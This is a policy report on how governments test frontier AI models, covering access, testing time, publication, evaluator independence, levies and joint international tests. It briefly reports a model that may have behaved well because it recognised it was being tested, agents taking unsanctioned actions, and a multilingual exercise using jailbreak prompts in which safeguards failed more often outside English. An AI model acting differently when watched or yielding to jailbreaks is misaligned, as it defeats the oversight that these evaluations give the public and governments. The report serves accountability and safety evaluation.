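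Developers have good reasons to limit this access. An outsider can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a helpful-only model would be valuable to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of the risk. This is plausible for a government body with vetted staff and secure rooms, but harder to judge for a small contractor. Charnock and colleagues also suggest black-box access for a minor update and full access when a model's abilities increase sharply, which seems sensible because deep access also takes up the developer's staff time.

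### Permission or legal power

| Tester | Basis for access | Since | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Voluntary cooperation | November 2023 | Yes |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | August 2024 | Yes |
| US security agencies | Voluntary framework | August 2026 | Yes |
| Canadian institute | Voluntary cooperation | November 2024 | Yes |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Not without risking a fine |

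The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release and allow it in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so voluntary access can produce a lot of testing.

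Evaluators can also lose access quickly. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Telegraph then reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, but had since dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried the story on 12 October, before the administration or either company had commented.

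If that account is right, Britain's testers lost and then regained access because of decisions in Washington. A British law would have given the institute a stronger claim to the models, but might not have secured access, because a company facing a request from its own government and a conflicting legal demand from a foreign one could delay its launch in the smaller market.

The EU has the most leverage because its market is large and its powers are now in force. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents, access general-purpose models to evaluate them and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million, so the largest developers could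 be fined far more than €15 million.

The EU AI Office can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, a year before the office could enforce them.

This power lets the office investigate models, but it doesn't put every new model through a public test. The European Commission's *Article 92* summarises its purposes as assessing compliance and investigating risks. The office must consult the AI Act's board of member states before it starts an investigation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale before anyone at the office has examined it.

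Canadian law doesn't appear to give the Canadian institute any right of access to models. Parliament never passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and the planned digital safety commission is a separate body that could compel audits, but for other purposes. The institute therefore has to ask developers for access, as it did in its memorandum with Cohere.

Companies may prefer some tests to others. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, told Hemmadi in 2024 that start-ups have to spend time and money on testing. She expected more of them to take part if the tests covered customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. It is reasonable for a company that sells to banks and hospitals to want such tests, but it gains little from a test of whether its model helps with weapons, which is one of the things a government most needs to know.

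### How much time testers get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Testers have often had much less time. For example, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

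Charnock and colleagues, citing METR and AISI on the limits of short access, say that three weeks or less is usually too little time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Testers with such short access rely on public benchmarks and simple attempts to bypass safeguards, so they find mainly the obvious problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model may have recognised them as tests. Testers need time, and ideally the developer's own transcripts, to determine whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

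The C$10 million unit described earlier would need 15 of its 24 technical staff to complete one in-depth evaluation in 20 business days. If it had only one week, it would have to drop most of the work.

The American framework's 30-day maximum is about 21 business days, close to the European minimum. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

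More testing time isn't always better, because developers keep changing a model until its release. Testers who start a month early may end up describing a version that nobody will use. It would be better to combine early access for the long tests with a quick check of the final version. Some testers have had longer access recently, so the examples from 2025 may understate how much time testers now get.

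### What "transparent" could mean

A government that evaluates a model can disclose that the test took place, which version of the model it tested and what access it had. It can also publish the methods, the scores, the raw outputs (the record of what the model did on each attempt) and the developer's response, including any changes the company made as a result.

People may take the news that a government tested a model as a sign that it is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore calls for clarity about how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could disclose. A reader who knows that testers had four days and a public interface will give much less weight to a finding of no problems.

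The table checks three publications against the list. Vector's study is there for comparison, since it covered models that were already on sale.

| What the public gets | UK–US report on Kimi K3 | US centre's announcement of over 40 evaluations | Vector's study of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the test | Yes | Only a total | Yes |
| Methods | Mostly | No | Yes, with code |
| Scores | Yes, with margins of error | No | Yes |
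| Raw outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's response | No | No | Not clear |

The Kimi K3 report covers its methods and scores well. UK AISI and CAISI described the tasks, the token limit, the number of attempts and how their simulated network differed from a real one. However, they referred readers to earlier reports for the formula that combines several tests into one score, and they described the leading American models as a group without naming them. They also updated the report on 12 August without noting what had changed. Together, these small faults make the comparison harder for an outsider to check.

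The UK institute's own reports on hacking tests similarly give success rates, numbers of attempts and token limits. The EU AI Office doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of a named model yet. Its powers are only four months old, and the Commission will keep the test tools that its contractors build.

The American centre publishes less consistently. It has released detailed comparisons of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, which NIST found to lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST says the centre's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. But the May 2026 announcement gave no names or results for the 40-odd evaluations. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department took the announcement down within a week.

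In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was supposed to publish findings on these topics "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber capabilities. The testers said that Moonshot's hosting had limited which cyber tests they could run, but this doesn't explain why they published nothing on censorship.

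By November the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the original order to stop. The centre was to keep testing for the government, so officials may still be learning a great deal that the public isn't. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its website still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*).

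### Reasons to hold results back

Some details of an evaluation are dangerous to publish. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to grow a virus is also a set of instructions, and a description of how testers got past a safeguard helps others do the same. This is a reason to withhold raw outputs and parts of the method, but a government can usually publish the score without revealing dangerous information.

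Evaluators also need to keep their questions out of models' training data. They can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test files. If a later model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained it on the test. A canary can help detect a leak but can't undo it, so it makes sense to keep the best tests private until they are too easy to be useful.

Trade secrecy mainly justifies withholding details of how a developer built its model. Before launch, it may also justify withholding the model's existence. After launch, there is little commercial reason to hide that a government tested the model, though the company may not like the result.

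Security classification is the broadest reason for withholding information, since it can cover everything on the list. Under the June 2026 order in the Federal Register, American agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and access to models comes with nondisclosure requirements. There are good reasons for this secrecy, because a hostile state could use published scores to choose which model to steal, and criminals could use them to find a free model that is good at hacking.

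That last worry is weaker than it looks, because anyone can test a free model. Criminals have strong reasons to do so, while a hospital's IT department probably won't. Senator Budd made a similar point about Chinese models in his June letter to Cairncross, one of the officials who had ordered the halt.

Secrecy also makes the published results less reliable. If an institute runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm. Publishing only the alarms would make the model look dangerous, and a dangerous model can look safe if the institute publishes only the clean results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting evaluations, therefore includes questions about how evaluators handle unpublished results and whether they tested other versions of the model without reporting it.

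Governments also withhold details that aren't hazardous. In November 2026 the Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Parts of those documents may well be sensitive, but rules on who gets early access to a model, and for how long, are not instructions for an attack.

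### Publishing in tiers

An evaluator could ease most of these conflicts by giving different groups access to different levels of detail. For the virus test, the institute could tell the public which model it tested, for how long and with what access, how the model scored against human experts, and how the developer responded. Vetted researchers could read the questions and transcripts in a "clean room", an isolated system from which they can't take copies. Only officials who need the most dangerous answers would see them.

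Before running a test, an institute can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the full set of questions. When it retires the test years later and releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. *Evaluation Cards* lists this among the ways to support transparency when full release isn't possible.

The Federation of American Scientists compares its proposal for outside assessors of AI with FedRAMP, the US federal programme for approving cloud services, in which cleared agencies keep the final decision. Outside assessment takes extra time and money, which matters when the government has only 30 days.

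The main weakness of tiers is that whoever assigns results to them can put an embarrassing score in the secret tier along with the dangerous answers. An institute could limit this by publishing how many results it withheld, giving a reason for each, and setting a date to review them. Canada could adopt these rules without legislation. Its institute's July 2026 advice to evaluators already covers much of what belongs in the public tier.

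Under Canada's October 2026 agreement with Britain, "sensitive reporting" will go through appropriate channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The two governments will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and explore coordinated evaluations. Their statement does not commit them to publishing any results. Canadian ministers could therefore learn from British testers that a popular model can break into company networks while Canadian companies hear nothing. Withholding the method of attack would be reasonable, but withholding the score as well would make it hard to call the evaluation transparent.

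## How can public evaluators stay independent of companies and ministers?

Public evaluators depend on developers for access to models and often for staff, who may later want jobs with those developers. They also depend on ministers for money and priorities, and ministers usually want their country's AI industry to grow. No single rule removes all four dependencies, and reducing one can increase another. For example, a levy on developers would free an institute from annual budget decisions but tie its income to the companies it tests.

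### Access that others can withdraw

The clearest case of lost access is the dispute of September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked companies to hold back new models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

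Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days. They seem to count from the first press report on 24 September. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by then, so the interruption probably lasted longer.

The Trump administration was already dictating in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

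A tester who fears losing access might also soften a report or avoid an awkward test. No public case of this is known, though self-censorship is hard to detect from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which appeared the day after the press reported that access had been restored, states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The timing is very weak evidence of self-censorship, because the institute has never had regulatory powers.

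Evaluators can also lose independence by helping the companies they test. AISI's stated work includes both testing leading systems and helping AI companies improve their safety. If its researchers help a company design a safeguard and then test it, they are partly evaluating their own work.

### Staff and their next employer

Elizabeth Kelly led the US institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, and she later joined the company. Rishi Sunak founded the UK institute as prime minister and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Neither move shows that Kelly or Sunak favoured a company while in office.

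Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, the British research funder. Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to develop a joint research agenda with ARIA.

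Drug regulation has a longer record of staff moving to industry. Bien and Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer and blood drug reviewers who had left the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later worked or consulted for the industry. Such moves can become this common when an industry and its examiners need the same rare skills, though the figures don't show that the reviewers had been lenient.

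### Ministers who set the budget and the subject

The UK institute got a new name and a narrower remit in 2025 without a vote in Parliament. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the new name in a letter to Onwurah ten days after announcing it.

The American cases are more serious. The White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and the administration later told the centre to stop publishing its research. Ministers and presidents are entitled to choose what public money pays for, including which risks to study first, but their control over whether finished results are published is much harder to defend.

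### Governments that promote AI

The same officials often promote AI and warn about it. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament that Britain should "seize that opportunity", then described AI agents' unsanctioned actions, including those in the UK institute's own test. The Cabinet Office has given Jade Leung posts at both the institute and the AI Taskforce, which is supposed to pursue growth. This gives the taskforce someone who is well informed about security, but makes it harder for the institute to stay independent.

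In 2024, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee wanted better governance and transparency in both the institute and its department to guard against regulatory capture, in which a public body starts to serve the industry it oversees.

No government is known to have suppressed an evaluation to protect a national AI company. The halt to publication in the United States comes closest, because the administration also wants American AI to dominate the market, but the public evidence doesn't show that this was the reason for the halt.

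### Founding an institute in statute

A statute could define the institute's job, give it the right to access models and limit the grounds for dismissing its director. Parliament could also let ministers set the institute's priorities but give them no say over its methods or results.

Canada's statistical agency offers a good model for keeping evaluators independent. Its chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned in 2010 after the government replaced the compulsory long-form census with a voluntary survey and suggested that he supported the change. In 2017, Parliament amended the Statistics Act to give the chief statistician authority over methods. The chief statistician can also require a minister to put an instruction about a statistical programme in writing and make it public before acting on it. A similar rule for AI evaluation would let a minister order more cyber tests but prevent the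 minister from secretly cancelling an embarrassing one.

A statute costs little money but can take a long time, as the British case shows. According to ControlAI, the government promised in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. When an MP asked about statutory powers that July, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In a September 2026 letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

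Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists testing before products reach the market among the weaknesses in existing protections.

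### Multi-year money and an arm's-length host

A five-year budget makes it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome report by cutting the next year's funding. But it protects an institute's funding better than its remit. The UK institute kept its budget when Kyle narrowed its remit. Even the funding is not fully protected in Canada, where multi-year agreements still depend on annual votes in Parliament. The main drawback of a five-year budget is that a government can't easily move the money if the institute does poor work.

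An arm's-length host such as CIFAR makes it harder for a minister to suppress a result, but it takes a share of the money for administration and may respond slowly to urgent requests.

The host, CIFAR, also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with ISED, which gives it nearly four times as much a year for the wider Pan-Canadian AI Strategy as for AI safety. CIFAR also receives money from corporations and other donors, according to Davidson, though this doesn't mean that AI companies influence its safety grants.

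### A duty to publish

Even an evaluator with multi-year funding and an arm's-length host may not publish its results. A duty to publish would require it to release each result by a set date, or to record that it had withheld something and why. Removing dangerous details before publication takes staff time, but costs little compared with the test itself. Developers might offer less voluntary access if they knew that poor results would be published, which is a good reason to combine the duty with a legal right of access.

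In the United States, officials needed only an order to stop the centre from publishing. If the law had required the centre to publish, the administration would have had to change the law or defend an exception.

### Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules

The simplest conflict rule requires staff to declare shares in AI companies and stay out of tests that could affect the shares' value. This matters for people who come from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose pay may have included a lot of stock. An evaluator should also stop working on a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job with it, since that is when they are most tempted to please the company.

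Canada's federal conflict-of-interest directive imposes a one-year cooling-off period on officials who leave designated posts. During that year, they may not take jobs with organisations they had significant official dealings with in the year before they left. The directive doesn't cover university researchers with CIFAR grants, because they are not public servants.

A year without work in the field is a serious setback for a technical specialist, and many would refuse the government job because of it. A shorter, paid break would be fairer. If the C$10 million testing unit described earlier lost four people a year to developers and paid each of them for six months at C$200,000 a year, it would spend C$400,000, or 4% of its budget. After six months, their knowledge of the latest secret tests would also be less valuable to a new employer.

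There is little direct evidence that rules on recusal, disclosure and paid breaks between jobs make evaluations more honest. They work best against obvious conflicts, such as negotiating for a job with a company while testing its model. They can do little about an evaluator's general wish to stay employable in a small industry. Recusal and disclosure should therefore apply to every evaluator, but paid breaks could be limited to senior staff and those with access to secret tests.

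### Several accredited evaluators

If several organisations evaluate models, a developer can't rely on one friendly tester, and a minister can't silence them all with one order. To check the evaluators' competence, an accreditor would examine each firm's staff, methods, security and finances before allowing it to do official tests, and could withdraw approval after poor work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK institute help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify firms that meet them. They also want the institute to build on an £11 million government fund for new assurance technology, since Britain's 2025 roadmap estimated that the domestic assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

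Using a separate accreditor is sensible. But an institute that set the rules and also helped British firms win contracts would become a promoter of the AI assurance industry, even if it stayed independent of the model developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also sees AI assurance as a possible British export, so the pressure to promote the industry is likely to grow.

Outside auditing has several supporters in the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit in January 2026 to promote audits of frontier developers, and helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would license the auditors, a milder requirement than mandatory licensing of models, which Trump's June order rules out.

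A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have allowed the state to approve private organisations that certify AI models. The non-profit Fathom promoted the idea, but the bill did not become law that year. An early version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

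Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is a well-known weakness. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired the firm that measured its pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

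The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than finding out what a new model can do. But the experiment gives much better evidence for central assignment and repeat checks than for accreditation alone. For AI, a public body would choose the tester, pay a fixed fee and ask a second tester to repeat some of the work.

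Under the earlier assumptions, an in-depth evaluation costs about C$360,000 in staff time and computing. Paying a second evaluator to repeat a quarter of it would add roughly C$90,000 per model, or C$720,000 a year for eight models. The supply of testers is a bigger obstacle than cost, because accredited firms would be less independent than they seem if they all hired the same specialists, such as SecureBio.

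### What drug companies' fees show about a levy

A levy would make developers pay for evaluation under a formula set by law. The longest-running comparable scheme comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets the FDA charge companies that apply to sell new drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data was about US$4.3 million in fiscal 2025. In recent years, fees of all kinds have paid for nearly half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

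The fees sped up approvals, as companies wanted. They paid for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their most pessimistic estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life.

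Evidence of capture is mixed. The GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before companies began paying fees to the FDA to 3.5% in the eight years after. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't avoid paying by disputing the result.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the harm came mainly from the deadlines attached to company fees. Companies help negotiate those deadlines because Congress renews the fee programme every five years, and the FDA could lose much of its review staff if the fees lapsed.

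An AI levy should therefore come without promises about how fast the evaluator will finish or how it will test. The American law also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level. Without such a rule, a finance minister could replace public money with the levy, leaving the evaluator with no extra money and more dependence on companies.

### A C$20 million example

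If five developers together earned C$4 billion a year from AI models in Canada, a 0.5% levy would raise C$20 million, about enough for two of the C$10 million testing units. The companies and revenues in the table are invented.

| Developer | Canadian revenue, C$ million | Levy of 0.5%, C$ million | Equal fee, C$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 1,000 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 600 | 3 | 4 |
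| D | 300 | 1.5 | 4 |
| E | 100 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 20 |

The equal fee would take 4% of company E's revenue but only 0.2% of company A's, so it would discourage small competitors. The percentage levy would avoid this, but half of the evaluator's income would come from A. If A left Canada, the evaluator would lose C$10 million and perhaps half its staff. Exempting E would hardly matter, since a rate of 0.51% on the other four would still raise C$20 million.

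The government could reduce A's influence by collecting the money itself and giving the evaluator a fixed sum for five years, regardless of revenue. A reserve of one year's income would cover a sudden loss. Charging per evaluation would be worse, because the evaluator would earn more by testing more models and developers could save money by avoiding tests.

Canada already funds its main bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, largely through charges on the institutions it supervises. Collecting a levy from five developers should be cheap, but calculating their Canadian revenue from AI would be harder, since a company may include an AI model in the price of office software.

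The trade risk may be the decisive argument against an AI levy. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Most of the developers that would pay an AI levy are American, and the White House might respond to the levy the same way. C$20 million is a very small part of the federal budget, so Canada could easily pay for independent testing from general taxes and avoid the dispute.

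### How independent is the Canadian institute?

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute appears to have no founding statute. It describes itself as led by ISED and cites no law that created it. As far as its public documents show, a minister could therefore rename it, change its priorities or close it with little more than an announcement.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) also leads Canada's AI strategy and lists commercialisation among the strategy's main aims. The institute's stated purpose includes responsible adoption of AI and innovation. When Evan Solomon renewed the security partnership with Britain in October 2026, he was also the minister responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, according to the joint statement. That agency funds AI adoption.

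Critics objected to this arrangement before the institute existed. Tech Policy Press' *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right* argued that the failed AI bill would have put oversight in a department whose priority was economic development, not public safety. The department's later work on the AI strategy drew similar complaints. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa describes a group that complained in a public letter that civil society and human rights experts were missing from the strategy's task force. The group boycotted the consultation and started its own.

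CIFAR can fairly call its programme "independent" of ministers in the choice of individual research projects. But ISED wrote the agreement's purpose, pays for it and will decide whether to renew it in 2029. The National Research Council's projects are not independent in this way, because the government directs them.

The programme also has close ties to the AI industry. Its two co-directors hold posts at Mila and the Vector Institute. According to McLauchlan, these institutes and Amii are part of a plan to raise US$100 million to invest in at least 55 start-ups they help develop. Some conflict of interest is hard to avoid in a country with only three national AI institutes, but researchers with a stake in a start-up shouldn't evaluate its products or its competitors'.

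There is no known case of the Canadian institute's staff moving to a developer they had tested, or of a minister suppressing one of its results. This is weak evidence of independence, because the institute has not published an evaluation of a frontier model under its own name.

Canada could fix several of these problems without a new law. ISED could add a duty to publish to its agreements with CIFAR and the National Research Council, require evaluators to disclose their company ties, and guarantee five years of funding for testing. The Standards Council of Canada, which already accredits laboratories, could work out how to accredit AI evaluators. A foreign or newly accredited tester should then evaluate Cohere's models, because ISED and Vector have financial ties to the company.

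## How do countries share the work of evaluation?

Governments share evaluation mainly through a network of ten public bodies, which has run three joint tests, and through agreements between pairs of countries. The savings can be large, because building a test costs the same whether one government uses it or ten do. But relying on one tester has risks. In the first joint test, three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems and got scores more than five points apart.

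### Why a small country would pool

In the C$10 million budget described earlier, new tasks, human baselines and the trial with novices cost C$1.56 million a year, about a third of the Canadian institute's annual funding outside CIFAR. If ten governments each paid for their own versions, they would spend C$15.6 million a year on much the same thing. Sharing one set would cost each of them C$156,000, plus the staff time needed to agree on what to build.

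The institutes would also be testing the same models, since a few companies make most of the frontier models used worldwide. A developer that gives ten institutes early access has to support ten teams in the weeks before a launch, when its own staff are busiest.

The scarcest resource is expertise, including knowledge of languages. A small institute in Singapore has little reason to employ an AI researcher who speaks Farsi, but Canada already had such a researcher.

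### The International Network

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the network's *Mission statement* (2024). The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada hosted the third in-person meeting, in Vancouver in July 2025.

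In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. Members also bring their own aims. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

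The Network doesn't appear to have a budget or testers of its own, so members staff each exercise themselves. Australia took part in a joint test nine months before it announced an institute. For the test, it borrowed researchers from organisations such as Data61, part of the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

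| Joint test | Models | What members tested | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Singapore for languages, Britain for hacking |
| July 2025 | Two models in each part | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

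Members have since concentrated on guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first best-practice guide in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The Network's *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) explains how to choose an existing test, get a model's best performance and fix faulty code.

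The guide covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out safeguard tests, tests of AI agents, trials with novices and tests of how a model tends to behave, which together cover most of what worries governments. It also leaves open whether evaluators can use versions of tests that need less computing, the question that matters most to a small country. France's institute has offered some advice on this, suggesting that evaluators first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

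### The multilingual test

The February 2025 exercise is the best example of how members divide the work. It tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

The testers started with 699 prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking prompts, written to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The other 448 concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, although they translated only part of the set for some languages. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

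Singapore ran the prompts through both models, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Speakers of each language then checked the third model's decisions. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, while Kenya covered Kiswahili and France covered French. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's; the testers did not reveal which was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10–15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so an English-only test would have made the model look less than half as vulnerable.

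The automated judge was less reliable than the totals suggested. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones and 8.9% of Farsi ones. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41. A tester relying on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The judge's most common mistake was accepting responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help.

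Canada's reviewers found problems that an English speaker would probably have missed. The judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. In Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

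Reviewers marked many Telugu responses as harmless because the answers had nothing to do with the question. A model can therefore pass a safety test because it barely understands the language, and a more fluent version might fail.

The results are weak evidence about the two models themselves. The testers did only one run per language, and one person reviewed all the Telugu responses. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The organisers kept the verdicts separate in the next exercise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites the earlier exercise as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

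The third exercise applied a similar method to AI agents, which did much worse. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the two agents safely handled, on average, only 46% and 23% of the fraud and data-leak tasks. Some failures came from the test itself, because translators had changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed.

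Giving the models more than a million tokens hardly improved their results in the hacking part, which Canada helped to analyse. The UK institute has since found that newer models keep improving up to 50 million tokens, so shared lessons about method can go out of date as quickly as test scores.

### The Alignment Project

Countries have also pooled money for alignment research. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the UK institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15.9 million (C$29 million). The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

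Its public funders include the UK institute, two British research funders, the Australian institute, and the Canadian institute with CIFAR. AISI also lists charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Canada's C$1 million is about 2% of the total, while OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21%.

The UK institute now runs a grant fund that gets a fifth of its money from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects get grants.

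The Alignment Project's first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. The UK government said that £27 million was available through the fund and that a second round would follow, but the project says on its website that the first round awarded all of that money. If the website is right, the second round needs new money.

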